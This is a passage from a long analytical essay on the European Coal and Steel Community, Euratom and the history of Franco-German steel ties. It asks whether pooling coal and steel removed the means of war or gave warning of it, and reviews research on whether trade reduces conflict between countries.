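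The Council met in Strasbourg on 14 May 1959. *France, Germany and Italy categorically reject High Authority plan* (Laybourn, 1959), a report for Le Monde, describes two heated sessions totalling nearly seven hours. Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg voted for the plan, and France, Germany and Italy voted against it. Under the voting rule, the plan would have passed with the added support of either France or Germany, but not of Italy alone. According to CVCE's later account, all six governments opposed direct intervention. That is hard to reconcile with the three votes in favour, though Luxembourg gave its vote only after repeated requests for a clear answer.

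Jean-Marcel Jeanneney, the French minister chairing the meeting, told reporters that most of his colleagues expected the market to improve and that a supranational body had no business restricting the output of individual firms. He denied that the Council was taking away a power the treaty had given the High Authority, and said the ministers had only declined to let it use that power for this plan. He was legally right, since France, Germany and Italy broke no rule by voting no. They used the check that the Dutch, who were on the losing side of this vote, had demanded in 1950.

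Belgium had threatened to separate its coal market from the rest of the Community if the Council decided nothing. That evening the ministers raised the fund for Belgian miners on short time from 2 million to 5 million dollars, allowed further subsidies from the Belgian government, and had the High Authority share the labour costs of closing pits. The Community could pay to ease the crisis in Belgium, but it could not get the larger members to share the cuts.

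The High Authority still acted against a government's wishes where it did not need the Council's consent. In January 1964, after the six failed to agree on how much to protect their steelmakers from cheap imports, it issued two recommendations for a minimum external tariff of 9 per cent. The French government deplored the use of the supranational method.

### Steel quotas after 1980

In 1967 the High Authority merged into the Commission of the European Communities, which took over its powers and also served a wider common market. The Commission used the crisis procedure for the first time in steel. From 1974 costly energy, weaker demand and new mills in developing countries left European producers with far too much capacity. In the first year of the slump, steel prices inside the Community fell by 40 per cent and export prices by half. The Commission tried voluntary limits, which it negotiated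 with Eurofer, a new producers' association, and then tried minimum prices. Some firms gave hidden rebates or delivered more than buyers had ordered, supposedly by accident, and the Commission fined about twenty of them in 1978 and 1979.

The vote for compulsory quotas came in autumn 1980, not in 1981 as Alter and Steinberg write. The European Commission's *Steel. Request for the Council's assent* (1980) is dated 6 October. The Council agreed in principle on 30 October, and the Commission issued the decision the next day, as an Advocate General's opinion in the collection of the Dutch publisher Sdu confirms. A British minister explained in Hansard (1981) that producers no longer trusted one another enough for a voluntary scheme to work, and that West Germany's was at first the only government to oppose quotas. It dropped its opposition in return for a policy of phasing out state aid to steel.

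The quotas went to firms, not to member states. According to Hansard (1980), they were intended to cut crude steel output in the last quarter of 1980 to 14.2 per cent below its level a year earlier. To enforce them, the European Commission recruited inspectors and required mills to keep standard records, which it listed in a separate decision: the numbered log of each cast of steel, daily output by machine and shift, staffing and stock movements, and invoices for raw materials, electricity, gas, fuel oil and oxygen. A mill that under-reported its steel would therefore also have had to explain why it had bought so much oxygen and power. According to Hansard (1983), two companies were fined for exceeding their quotas for the last quarter of 1980, followed by four, seven and nine for the first three quarters of 1981.

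This was the most intrusive control the Community ever exercised, covering about 80 per cent of steel products. Alter and Steinberg doubt that it changed much, because governments kept rescuing their own firms while the Commission was limiting those firms' sales. France nationalised its steel industry in these years, as Article 83 allowed. Alter and Steinberg also cite the economist Kent Jones, who found that cheating on prices stopped only when higher input costs made the official prices profitable. Inspectors caught and fined some offenders, but the fines don't indicate how many firms they missed.

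The governments accepted in 1980 what they had refused in 1959, partly because they had already spent heavily trying to solve the problem separately and had failed. They now agreed that the old capacity had to close, and unelected officials in Brussels could take the blame for the closures. Alter and Steinberg add that the treaty was due to expire in 2002, so a government could give the Commission large powers without fearing that it would keep them permanently.

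The last quotas ended in June 1988. When steel slumped again in the early 1990s, firms in Italy, Spain, Portugal and eastern Germany asked for the same help, and the governments refused. The Commission announced in March 1991 that it would let the treaty run out, and the treaty expired on schedule in July 2002 with little public notice.

### Haas, Diebold and the evidence of integration

Ernst Haas, an American political scientist, studied the Community's early years and concluded in 1958 that "political integration is taking place". In his theory, once a common body made the rules for an industry, firms and unions would lobby that body, come to see their fortunes as tied to it, and defend it. Other industries would then want the same arrangement, and people's loyalties would gradually move from the nation to the larger community. Haas pointed to the High Authority's influence, growing trade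 in coal and steel across the frontiers, and interest groups that had begun to organise on a European scale.

William Diebold, an American economist, studied much the same period and in 1959 found little evidence that the Community itself had changed the pattern of production or trade. Three decades later, the historian John Gillingham also judged that its economic impact was slight and that few of its policies had demonstrable effects, though he rated its political importance much more highly.

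Haas and Diebold could both accept that trade had grown, but they differed over what would have happened without the Community. Diebold has the better case on trade. Western Europe was booming in the 1950s, and the common market had no coal and steel tariffs to remove in 1953, so much of the growth would probably have come anyway. His finding does not refute Haas on politics, however, because firms and unions can reorganise around a new authority before it changes how much coal and steel crosses borders.

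Later events are a more direct test of Haas's political claim. Alter and Steinberg argue that his conditions were met in the 1980s, when European associations of steelmakers bargained with the Commission over prices and output, and Community labour policies brought workers real benefits. If the theory were right, those groups should have defended the Community. But the firms that appealed to the Commission in the 1990s wanted support from any public body that would give it, and no coalition formed to save the Community. The wider common market that the six founded in 1957 is better evidence for Haas, since cooperation did spread beyond coal and steel. But the governments gave its Commission less power over them than the High Authority had on paper. The new Commission could take a disobedient state to court but could not withhold money from it.

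Alter and Steinberg call the Community "mainly a paper tiger", and add in their working-paper version that its tools went almost unused before the 1980s. They grant that it helped to reassure Germany's neighbours, and that later European treaties borrowed from its text and its Court. Their description is somewhat harsh on the High Authority's dealings with firms, given the levy, the inspections and the fines. It fits the High Authority's dealings with governments much better, since the members used it when enough of them wanted a common response and otherwise acted separately.

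The treaty gave the High Authority few ways to make a government comply. Under Article 88 it first had to hear the government's case, record the breach in a reasoned decision and set a deadline. The government then had two months to appeal to the Court. If it lost, or let the deadline pass, the High Authority could withhold money it owed that state, or let the other members discriminate against its coal and steel, but only if two-thirds of the Council agreed. If that failed too, the High Authority could only bring the matter before the Council, where the disobedient government had a seat. Schuman had proposed placing all French and German coal and steel production under a common authority, but the six governments created a regulator that could inspect and fine the firms, and kept the mines and mills within their own reach.

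## Whether pooling removed the means of war

Suppose a member government used police to take back control of the mines and mills on its soil, told their managers to stop paying the levy and to ignore the High Authority in Luxembourg, and announced that it had left the Community. This would break the treaty, which was to run for fifty years and had no exit clause. But the government would still have the furnaces, stocks and workers, and the High Authority had no guards to send. If pooling had removed the means of war, the government would now lack something it needed to fight.

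### What the government would lack

Whether pooling removed the means of war depends on the country. The shares below come from the output figures in CVCE's *The production of coal and steel in Europe* (1959). The total it prints for coal in 1958 is wrong, so the coal shares for that year use the sum of the national figures.

| | Coal, 1952 | Coal, 1958 | Steel, 1952 | Steel, 1958 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
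| West Germany | 52% | 54% | 38% | 39% |
| Saar | 7% | 7% | 7% | 6% |
| France | 23% | 23% | 26% | 25% |
| Belgium | 13% | 11% | 12% | 10% |
| Italy | under 1% | under 1% | 8% | 11% |
| Luxembourg | none | none | 7% | 6% |
| Netherlands | 5% | 5% | 2% | 2% |

The Saar, a German-speaking mining district on the French border, belonged to the French economic area until July 1959. It then joined the West German economic area, giving West Germany about 45 per cent of the six countries' steel and 60 per cent of their coal, based on 1958 figures.

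West Germany could have carried on almost unchanged. It made 22.8 million tons of steel in 1958, compared with 17.9 million in 1938 in the same statistical series. It would have lost the iron ore of Lorraine and Luxembourg, but ore was also sold elsewhere. European countries outside the Community supplied 66 per cent of its ore imports in 1955, according to *The Community's Relations with the Outside World* (1956), a High Authority bulletin issued in Washington.

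If the other members had cut off its supplies, France would have kept the Lorraine ore and an industry that made 14.6 million tons of steel in 1958, more than twice its 1938 output, but it still depended on coke from the Ruhr. Italy was much more exposed. In 1958 it mined 0.7 million tons of coal and made 6.3 million tons of steel but only 2.1 million tons of iron, so most of its steel must have come from scrap or imported iron. Luxembourg had no coal. Cutting off supplies would therefore have worked best against Italy and Luxembourg, the members that worried their neighbours least.

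War would also have cut every member off from the High Authority's credit. In 1957 the High Authority borrowed 35 million dollars in New York and lent it to thirteen firms. Loans of that size were useful for building a coke oven, but the prospect of losing them would not have held back a government set on war.

If a government had openly seized its country's mines and steelworks, the other governments would have known the same day. Inspectors would have been locked out, and foreign steelmakers would soon have stopped receiving coal. But a government that had already abandoned the pool had little to fear from the treaty's penalties. The procedure against disobedient states was slow, and it could end only in discrimination against their coal and steel. Any stronger response would have required military force.

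### Coal from America, and oil

French dependence on Ruhr coke is the best remaining argument that pooling denied a country the means of war, and the High Authority had some control over that coke. *Address given by René Mayer on the ECSC's Annual Report* (Mayer, 1957) is a speech to the Community's Assembly by Monnet's successor as president of the High Authority. Mayer said that the High Authority checked the delivery schedules of the three agencies that sold Ruhr coal and could veto them. Some steelworks, chemical firms and public utilities owned pits in the Ruhr and had first claim on the coal. The High Authority had persuaded several of them to limit that claim and take a reasonable share of imported coal instead. It relied on the firms' consent because it wanted to avoid declaring a shortage and having to ration coal for everyone.

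Meanwhile, the cheap American coking coal that Alter and Steinberg describe was weakening the Ruhr's hold on French steel. American coal was cheap over the decade, but its price varied considerably. In 1954 and 1955, when business was slack, some of the Community's mines had to cut their export prices to match American coal delivered in Europe. By the end of 1956, in a boom, American coal cost more than the Community's own, yet the Community was still buying about three-quarters of the American coal sold to western Europe. By the 1959 glut, American coal was cheap again.

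Ships could bring American coal, and a government willing to pay for a war would also pay extra for coke. But it would have needed American permission. In the winter of 1956–57 Washington stopped issuing export licences for steel scrap, which European mills badly needed. It soon narrowed the ban to heavy scrap and later began to license some of that too. Mayer's officials got two American departments to send representatives to Luxembourg in April 1957 to see what the mills required. A French government that replaced Ruhr coke with American coal would still have depended on a foreign supplier, and the United States could close its ports. On this evidence the United States had more power than the High Authority to deny steel to a European country.

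Mayer expected coal to stay scarce. He told the Assembly that the six countries "must always be structurally an importer of coal" unless activity fell startlingly, and he worried that firms were investing too little in mines. The glut soon proved him wrong, though he had already cited one of its causes, competition from oil, as one reason investors avoided the mines.

Oil also weakened the case for denial, because tanks, lorries and aircraft ran on it and the treaty covered only coal and steel. When the six governments asked the High Authority to propose a common policy for all conventional energy, Mayer reported complaints that it was exceeding its jurisdiction. The High Authority was also paying for research into smelting with less coke and making steel with none. There were good economic reasons for this research, but success would have made the pooled coal less necessary to everyone,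 including a country that wanted to fight.

### How much steel an army needs

Withholding steel would also have been an impractical way to stop a country rearming, because even heavy rearmament can take a small share of the supply. The Soviet Union was arming heavily in 1951, and by one estimate its weapons factories used about 9 per cent of the country's finished steel. To stop rearmament on that scale, an authority would have had to withhold more than nine-tenths of the steel, since a determined government could give its arms factories first call on the rest. No country could run railways or build houses on what remained, and no member of the Community would have signed a treaty that allowed such a cut. Withholding steel could hardly have prevented a war from starting, though it might have shortened a long war between industrial powers, which takes a far larger share of the supply.

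A comparable figure for the six is harder to find. In Hansard's *Germany Steel Production*, a British minister says that 2.5 million tons of West German steel went to Western defence countries, through direct and indirect exports, in eleven months of 1951. That is a large amount compared with an output of 13.5 million tons, but it doesn't show how much of the steel was used for weapons.

The High Authority could limit a country's steel output only by setting quotas during a glut. When British officials asked whether the treaty's investment rules would check an excessive expansion of German steel, the French replied that the rules were not meant to restrain capacity in any country. Between 1952 and 1956, West German steel output rose by 47 per cent and French output by 24 per cent.

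### France at war

France fought wars after the pooling began, which is the clearest evidence that members still had the means of war. It was already fighting in Indochina when the High Authority began work in August 1952, and it continued until 1954. In November 1954 a rebellion began in Algeria, which became a war and lasted until 1962. In the autumn of 1956 France and Britain attacked Egypt, which had nationalised the Suez Canal.

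None of this broke the treaty. Article 79, as reproduced in CVCE (1997), limited the treaty to the members' European territories, and no article restricted what a government did with steel. But a Ruhr mine that cut off a French steelworks in protest against the Algerian war would probably have violated the treaty's ban on discrimination by nationality.

The wars did not stop the members from cooperating either. On 6 November 1956, while the Suez operation was still under way, Adenauer was in Paris to talk to Guy Mollet, the French prime minister. The High Authority's bulletin quotes The Economist on how fiercely Germans criticised the attack, but it also reports that the two men settled most of their differences over the next European treaties.

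These wars are a limited test of the pool, because the Vietnamese, the Algerians and the Egyptians had no heavy industry to match France's, and nobody had promised that the pool would keep France out of Africa or Asia. But the wars do show that France still had an arms industry and an army it could send abroad without asking the pool's High Authority in Luxembourg. West Germany did not have the same freedom, because treaties other than the pool's limited its forces.

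### The same idea with nuclear material

Denying a state the materials for war is much more likely to work when the material is rare, few plants can make it and inspectors can weigh it by the kilogram. Enriched uranium and plutonium, the fissile materials used in nuclear bombs, fit this description far better than steel. In 1955, after leaving the High Authority, Monnet promoted a European atomic community. The six governments signed the treaty creating Euratom in Rome on 25 March 1957.

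On paper, Euratom's powers went well beyond those of the coal and steel pool. The treaty made the Community the owner of all fissile material subject to its controls (CVCE, 1997). A supply agency had first option on whatever members produced and the sole right to sign supply contracts. Plants had to keep operating records that accounted for the material, and the Commission (Euratom's executive) could require them to deposit any surplus in stores that it controlled. Inspectors could enter at any time. If they were refused entry, the president of the Court had three days to rule on a warrant, and in an emergency the Commission could order the inspection at once. The Commission could also put an offending firm under outside management for up to four months, or take its material.

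Two further articles removed most of the military effect. Article 87 gave whoever properly held the material "the widest rights" to use and consume it, so Community ownership was largely bookkeeping. Article 84 exempted material from inspection once a government was specially preparing it for defence or had placed it in a military establishment. The inspectors' basic task was to check that materials were "not diverted from their intended uses as stated by the users", so a government that stated a military use and kept to it was complying with the rules.

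France had insisted on the exemption. Deschamps reports in *Euratom and France's military plans* that the heads of the French atomic energy commission at first feared having to share their discoveries. They changed their minds when they saw that the six might pay for part of the civilian programme, perhaps including a uranium enrichment plant, which would free French money for weapons. West Germany objected that the exemption broke the principle of equal treatment, since the Germans had given up making nuclear weapons in 1954 and would be indirectly helping French military research. Paul-Henri Spaak, the Belgian foreign minister, proposed that members delay making such weapons for several years, but the French interpreted the proposal so narrowly that it bound them to very little. Because of the Suez crisis, the French government then concluded that it needed a bomb as soon as possible. Adenauer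 gave way in January 1957 because he wanted the common market treaty that the six were negotiating at the same time.

CVCE reports that in December 1956 France demanded a preferential supply of fissile material for ten years and declared that Euratom's ownership and monopoly were not negotiable. This was an unusual position for a government hoping to escape control. France apparently took it because it expected common ownership to bring in uranium and knew that ownership would not extend to the weapons plants.

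*Nuclear Policy in the EU from a Legal and Institutional Point-of-View* records that France tested its first bomb in 1960, eight years after Britain. Euratom was then two years old. Its controls still had some value, because a state that had renounced the bomb had no military use to declare, so its material stayed open to inspection. In practice, that state was West Germany. This unequal treatment came from what each government had promised outside Euratom.

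Neither treaty, therefore, denied its members the means of war. The coal and steel treaty gave the High Authority no way to keep steel from an army, and by the late 1950s France and Germany could have found substitutes for most of what they bought from each other. Euratom did have the tools for denial, but the governments agreed not to use them on the one member that was building a bomb. France and Germany's need for each other's coke and ore, to the extent that it existed, did not prevent war in 1939. This weakens the remaining argument for Schuman's phrase, that the two countries could not have fought each other for years without those supplies.

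### The High Authority's figures as a warning system

Detection requires less of an authority, which only has to observe. Everyone would have noticed an open seizure. It would have been harder to detect a government that stayed in the Community, kept paying the levy, and secretly sent more of its steel to arms factories.

The High Authority had the right to demand and check figures, and it used this right to collect a great deal of information. From 1953 it published regular statistics on steel. By 1962 the Statistical Office of the European Communities was publishing them every two months as *Eisen und Stahl*, which covered iron, steel, ore, scrap and foreign trade and included monthly series for each country. Firms also had to declare their larger investment projects, and Mayer said that his staff studied the declarations day by day. A European Coal and Steel Community survey of investment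 from 1952 to 1960 left out only small firms, which together made less than 1 per cent of the coal and less than 3 per cent of the steel. A steelworks of any size would therefore have been very hard to hide.

Investment plans might have given the earliest warning, because a new rolling mill takes years to build. But under the treaty, the High Authority gave its opinion on a project only to the firm and to "the government concerned", presumably the firm's own, and published just a list of the opinions it had issued. Mayer confirmed that professional secrecy kept it from publishing the opinions themselves. If the High Authority had thought a new German plate mill made no commercial sense, the German government would have heard its reasons, while the French government would have learned only that an opinion existed. High Authority officials might have warned the French privately, at the risk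 of a suit for damages if they revealed a firm's secrets.

The published output figures had a different weakness, in that tonnage alone would have misled a French official about when West Germany was rearming. In the letter that Adenauer remembered, Schuman expected rearmament to appear first as a rise in coal, iron and steel output. West German steel output rose from 13.5 million tons in 1951 to 15.8 million in 1952. Putting 9 per cent of its steel into weapons in 1952, the Soviet share, would have taken roughly 1.5 million tons, less than that year's increase of 2.3 million. By Schuman's test, output growth up to 1956 would have repeatedly suggested rearmament, though West Germany had no army for most of those years. In 1958, steel output fell by 7 per cent while the new army was growing.

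The High Authority could have distinguished rearmament from an economic boom only by tracing steel to its buyers, which its ordinary powers did not allow. The treaty defined an "enterprise" as a firm that produced coal or steel or, for some purposes, one that dealt in them. A factory that bought steel plate to make tanks did not count. Inspectors could examine a steelmaker's books and might have noticed an unusual customer there, but they had no right to visit that customer.

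The figures may also have added little to what governments already knew. Before the High Authority existed, the British minister could tell Parliament how much steel West Germany had produced in 1951, partly because British officials still helped to supervise German industry. As that supervision ended, common definitions and checked returns became more useful to West Germany's neighbours. The Germans also gained something new, because no Allied body had ever obliged France to open its mills to outside inspectors. By 1963 an official West German series, *Monatszahlen zur Montanunion* (1963), carried monthly coal and steel figures for every member country, along with British and American ones for comparison.

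It is unclear whether any government read these numbers for signs of rearmament. The foreword to the German series presents them as a way to follow economic developments, and the preface to the Community's bulletin offers them to governments and other interested parties as useful data on the industry. Mayer, in a long address on coal, scrap, wages and loans, never mentioned watching for war preparations. This silence is weak evidence that nobody used the figures that way, because an intelligence officer who did would not have said so publicly. Still, the known uses were commercial, and the claim that the figures reassured anyone about German arms rests on Schuman's hopes in 1950.

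The view that pooling worked by detection is therefore only partly right. The Community made it hard for a member to build up its steel industry unseen, and France and Germany could see equally well into each other's industries. But neither could see what the other's steel was for. Euratom's inspectors could compare a plant's declared use of uranium with its actual use, whereas steel buyers in the Community never had to declare a use.

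## Whether economic ties prevent war

Even if pooling neither removed the means of war nor gave good warning of one, it may have worked by tying the two economies together so closely that a break would have done both too much damage. Coal and steel had already tied France and Germany together twice before 1950, first through trade and cross-border ownership and later through a cartel, and both times the two countries still went to war.

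### Ore, coke and the war of 1914

*The growth of business integration in the Western European mining regions* (Banken, 2010) describes how ironworks in Lorraine and Luxembourg came to rely mainly on Ruhr coke after 1870, while their ore went to the Saar, to Belgium and partly to the Ruhr. Some of this trade was within Germany, which had annexed part of Lorraine in 1871, but trade across the new border with France also grew quickly just before the First World War. French ore exports to Germany rose from 1.7 million tons in 1909 to 2.8 million in 1912, and German coal exports to France rose from 3 million to 5.7 million.

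Firms also bought mines across the border. The de Wendel family, with ironworks in both French and German Lorraine, began mining coal near Hamm, in the Ruhr, in 1902. Three French iron companies bought a coalfield near Aachen in 1910 and founded a colliery there a year later. The Röchling family, steelmakers in the Saar, gave the steelworks at Longwy in French Lorraine a share in another coal concession near Aachen in exchange for half of an ore-mining company at Valleroy. August Thyssen, one of the largest Ruhr industrialists, acquired ore mines in Normandy to feed a steelworks he was planning. These owners had more to lose from a war than ordinary traders, because an enemy government could seize their mines.

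According to Banken, the firms did this mostly for commercial reasons. Cartels had pushed up the price of coal, coke and pig iron, and a steelmaker with its own mine could avoid paying it. He finds that this investment grew regardless of Franco-German relations, at least until about 1905. After that, national politics influenced the companies more. German firms came to believe that their supplies were safe only if they owned the deposits and the deposits lay inside Germany, and during the war they therefore demanded annexations.

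German steelmakers' main target was the Briey basin, just across the French border. Germany had left it to France in 1871 because its high-phosphorus ore seemed worthless. A few years later the Thomas process, a way of removing phosphorus from steel, made the ore valuable, and by 1913 Briey supplied about 70 per cent of France's iron ore. German troops occupied the basin during the First World War. The steelmakers campaigned openly to keep it, arguing that their industry had no secure future without it, and keeping it became a German war aim.

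The war grew out of a crisis in the Balkans, not out of the ore trade, and the campaign for Briey came after the fighting had begun. But the trade did not prevent the war, and once the fighting started, German dependence on French ore became an argument for conquest. Economic ties may have helped earlier, when France and Germany twice came close to war over Morocco, in 1905 and 1911, and drew back. Even ties that make war less likely will sometimes fail, so one failure cannot show how often they succeed.

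### The steel cartel of 1926

The second attempt was a formal agreement, the International Steel Cartel, which steelmakers from Germany, France, Belgium and Luxembourg founded on 30 September 1926 to limit production and raise prices. Berger (1995) sets out its rules in *Les effets de la grande crise sur les relations franco-allemandes*. Germany's quota was 40.45 per cent of the agreed output and France's was 31.89 per cent, with the rest going to Belgium, Luxembourg and the Saar. Each country paid a dollar into a common fund for every ton it made, and four dollars for every ton above its quota. A country that stayed below its quota got two dollars back for each missing ton, up to a tenth of the quota.

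Although some people welcomed the International Steel Cartel as a sign of Franco-German reconciliation, François de Wendel, president of the French steelmakers' association and a member of parliament, said in 1926 that it mattered economically but not politically, because similar agreements had existed before 1914 and had prevented nothing. *Cooperation and Rivalry in the International Steel Cartel, 1926–1933* (Barbezat, 1989) describes one of these earlier agreements, a short-lived 1907 export cartel for structural steel that gave Germany 73.45 per cent of the trade and France 11.5 per cent.

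Four months after the new cartel began, German mills had produced so far above their quota that they owed 2.69 million dollars in fines, and they demanded a larger share. By 1928 the members had cut the fine for small excesses to one dollar a ton. The cartel broke down in the depression, but the steelmakers rebuilt it, and the new version took effect on 1 June 1933, four months after Hitler became chancellor. It worked much better, selling exports through a single office in each country and controlling 85 per cent of the international market by 1938. French and German steelmakers were therefore cooperating most successfully while Germany was preparing for war.

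The French and German delegates also got on well in person. In the meetings that Berger reconstructs from German archives, they often took the same side against the Belgians and Luxembourgers, who had small home markets and depended on exports. Meanwhile, the French and German trade press exchanged insults about dumping and reparations. Berger writes that businessmen kept up their relations after 1933 by pretending to ignore the political realities.

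Several people outside the industry expected more of cartels. In *Transnational Practices Governing European Integration*, Kaiser quotes Arthur Salter, a British official who had worked with Monnet in the First World War. Salter argued in 1932 that cartels cut across national frontiers and would create interests opposed to competitive nationalism. The British government later hoped that cartels would moderate Nazi foreign policy, but was disappointed. The business ties continued even after war began. When the German state's Hermann Göring works tried to take over ARBED, Luxembourg's big steelmaker, a Deutsche Bank director with close links to the Ruhr bought shares to protect it.

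Yet the cartel is a poor test of whether economic ties prevent war, because it did not make the two economies more dependent on each other. Barbezat concludes that it failed to fix its members' shares of production but did limit trade between them, which helped each country's own cartel control its home market. If French buyers get less German steel, they lose less when the supply stops. Germany did depend heavily on foreign ore. Donges notes in *Import Dependence and Strategic War Planning* (2024) that German steelmakers made up for the Lorraine ore they lost after 1918 by importing more. But an industry can depend on imports without depending on the country its government plans to attack. The war of 1939 shows that friendly relations between producers do not keep the peace, which is a narrower point than de Wendel's.

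### Private deals and public authority

Supporters of the Community answer that both precedents were private arrangements. Before 1914 nobody could promise a Ruhr steelmaker that French ore would keep coming, or promise a Lorraine steelmaker that the Ruhr coal syndicate would charge a fair price. A firm could protect itself only by owning the mine, and the mine was safe only while the state it lay in left it alone. A firm in that position could easily come to want the frontier moved. A public authority with the power to forbid discrimination would have given both firms what they needed without moving the frontier. The cartel of 1926 could not do this. Its members answered to shareholders, reduced the fines when they hurt, and let the agreement lapse in a slump. No parliament had ratified it, and it restricted trade, whereas the Community's treaty was meant to open it.

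The point about supply is persuasive because it addresses the fear that Banken found among German firms before 1914. But private and public arrangements differed less in practice than this answer requires. German steelmakers sent reports on the cartel's meetings to their ministries, which urged them to keep up their French connections. In 1931 the two governments set up a joint economic commission, partly to encourage such agreements.

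The Community's treaty changed the law much more than it changed how the steel industry worked. The Community took over many of the prewar steel cartel's people and habits. Tony Rollman, a Luxembourger who had worked in the cartel's secretariat in 1935 and 1936, became the High Authority's director for steel. His counterpart for coal had spent twelve years in the German coal cartel. Kaiser reports that steel producers formed a joint export cartel in 1953, the Community's first full year, and that Monnet decided the treaty did not seem to forbid it. By 1958 the High Authority had handled 104 merger cases and prohibited none.

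A more serious problem with the answer is that a public authority can reassure a government that wants secure supplies, but it has little influence over one that wants war for other reasons. Germany joined the League of Nations in 1926, the year of the cartel, and withdrew in October 1933. A body like the High Authority might have weakened the case for seizing Briey in 1914, but its weak sanctions against governments would probably not have stopped Hitler in 1939.

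### Trade and conflict across many countries

Two wars cannot show whether economic ties make war less likely on average, so economists and political scientists have compared many countries. The political scientists John Oneal and Bruce Russett found in 1999 that pairs of countries that traded more fought less. Others reached the same result, but Katherine Barbieri found the opposite. Martin, Mayer and Thoenig (2008), in *Make Trade Not War?*, point out that Barbieri did not control for distance. Neighbours trade more than distant countries and also quarrel more, so leaving distance out can make trade look like a cause of conflict. They add that neither side had tested a model in which trade and war affect each other.

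Their own model treats war as a negotiation that failed. Two governments in a dispute would lose less in total by settling it, but each knows more than the other about how well it would do in a war. Each therefore has a reason to exaggerate its chances and hold out for better terms. If war would cost little more than peace, they hold out too long and the talks fail. The chance that a dispute escalates is

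*P* = 1 − (*C* / *V*)²

where *C* measures how much worse war is than peace for the two countries, and *V* measures how much each side knows that the other does not. Trade enters through *C*:

*C* = *σλ*/(*σ* − 1) + *τ*₁*b* − [*λ*/(*σ* − 1) − *τ*₂]*m*

Here *b* is what a country imports from its rival and *m* what it imports from everyone else, both as shares of its income. War destroys a share *λ* of the country's productive capacity, and raises the cost of trading with the rival by *τ*₁ and with other countries by *τ*₂. *σ* measures how easily buyers can replace one country's goods with another's. Imports from the rival make war more costly, while imports from the rest of the world make it less costly as long as war does not disrupt them much, because a country with many other suppliers is hurt less by losing one.

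The first equation also answers the common objection that no government would let lost exports decide a question of life and death. If *C* is 95 per cent of *V*, the chance of escalation is 9.8 per cent. If lost trade adds just 2 per cent to *C*, the chance drops to 6.1 per cent. In a close negotiation, the prospect of losing trade can therefore be enough to prevent war, even if that loss is small compared with the deaths and ruined cities.

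To test the model, Martin and colleagues used records of armed disputes between 1950 and 2000. They counted a conflict whenever one country made a show of force against another, used force, or fought a war with at least a thousand military deaths. Their main sample has 223,788 observations, each covering one pair of countries in one year. Only 1,223 of these involve a conflict, and 134 a war, so the results are mostly about disputes short of war, such as mobilisations, blockades and border clashes.

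They first checked how much trade a conflict destroys. Trade between the two opponents was 22 or 38 per cent lower than normal in the year of the conflict, depending on the method, and took more than a decade to recover fully. Imports from other countries fell by about 5 per cent at most, and exports to them did not measurably fall. Both conditions of the model therefore held.

They then estimated how trade affects the risk of conflict and found a noticeable effect only between countries close to each other. For countries less than 1,000 kilometres apart, they calculated the risk in 2000, then recalculated it with trade at its 1970 level.

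| Trade assumed in the calculation | Chance of a conflict in a year |
|---|---|
| All trade as it was in 2000 | 4.46% |
| Trade between the two countries as in 1970 | 4.81% |
| Trade with all other countries as in 1970 | 3.41% |
| All trade as in 1970 | 3.67% |

Trade between two typical neighbours, relative to their incomes, grew by 154 per cent over those thirty years. On these figures, that growth lowered their risk of conflict by about 7 per cent. But their trade with the rest of the world also grew, which raised the risk by more, so globalisation as a whole made conflict between neighbours 21 per cent more likely. The evidence for the second effect is stronger, because that effect survived nearly every check, while the peaceful effect of trade between the two countries often lost statistical significance.

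Other researchers disagree about the effect of trade with the rest of the world. The Cato Institute, an American think tank, cites research finding that general openness to trade reduces conflict, perhaps because a country at war loses business with third countries, which prefer peaceful partners. Martin and colleagues found that war reduced trade with third countries only slightly, which counts against this explanation, at least for the period after 1950.

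If Martin and colleagues' model is right, peace should have become less secure in the 1950s once French steelmakers could turn to American coking coal, because France then stood to lose less from a break with Germany. But the model may not fit heavy industry well, because it assumes that goods from different countries can replace one another. American coal could replace Ruhr coal, but it could not replace iron ore, which a furnace needs as well as coal. Martin and colleagues accept that where goods are needed together, trade with third countries might even reduce the risk of war.

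### Countries that expect peace

All such studies have difficulty separating the effect of economic ties from the effect of whatever led countries to expect peace. A steelmaker will not build a mill that runs on coke from a country it expects its government to fight, and a government will not let its own mines close if it may soon need them. Countries that expect peace therefore trade more and sign more agreements. They also fight less, for the same reasons that they expected peace, so a study may find that trading partners rarely fight even if trade did nothing to prevent war.

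Martin and colleagues compared each year's conflicts with trade four years earlier, so that a sudden crisis could not affect both. They also controlled for things that might promote both trade and peace, such as alliances, democracy, similar voting at the United Nations and the two countries' record of conflict over the previous twenty years. With these adjustments, neighbours that traded more with each other still had fewer conflicts, though the link was only weakly significant.

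A stricter method compares each pair of countries only with itself at other times, which controls for any lasting friendship or hostility between them. With this method, trade between two countries no longer appeared to make war between them less likely. Martin and colleagues blame bad data, since countries in conflict record their trade with each other poorly. They may be right, but the same result would also appear if friendly countries simply trade more.

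Their last method used two causes of changes in trade that had nothing to do with relations between the two countries. One was the tariff preferences that the European Community gave to poor countries from 1971, which drew those countries' trade towards Europe. The other was economic growth in third countries, which gives a pair of countries new trading partners and so shifts some of their trade away from each other. Using only the changes in trade that these two factors predicted, they again found that trade between two countries reduced conflict between them, and this time the result was strongly significant. This finding depends on the assumption that growth elsewhere affects conflict between a pair only through trade, which could be wrong if, for instance, a growing neighbour also sells them weapons.

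This is the study's best evidence that trade itself keeps the peace, but it leaves out France and Germany. Martin and colleagues had to exclude every country that had granted such preferences, including the members of the European Union, because the decisions to grant them might have been political.

Trade agreements complicate the problem because governments sometimes sign them out of fear of war. Martin, Mayer and Thoenig's *The geography of conflicts and free trade agreements* (2010) found that old and recent wars have different effects, and that recent ones make an agreement harder to negotiate. The published version, *The Geography of Conflicts and Regional Trade Agreements* (2012), reports that pairs of countries with more past wars were more likely to sign one. France and Germany in 1950 had both a long record of war and a very recent one, so this research gives no clear prediction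 for them. Hinz, an economist at the Kiel Institute, used data on political events and also found that geopolitics influences which partners countries choose and how closely they integrate.

Vicard (2012), in *Trade, conflict, and political integration*, finds that deep agreements (customs unions and common markets) reduce the probability of war between their members, while shallow ones (free trade agreements and agreements limited to certain goods) have no effect. He also finds that the countries that form deep agreements tend to be those with many disputes, which makes it harder to attribute the reduction to peaceful countries choosing to form them.

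Vicard's leading example is European integration, but the Community is hard to place in his scheme. Its court and executive made it deeper than most customs unions, yet it covered only two industries, and he found that agreements limited to certain goods had no effect. The general common market that the six founded in 1957 fits his description of a deep agreement much better. If his result applies to France and Germany, it is probably stronger evidence that the common market helped keep the peace than that pooling coal and steel did.

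### From averages to one pair

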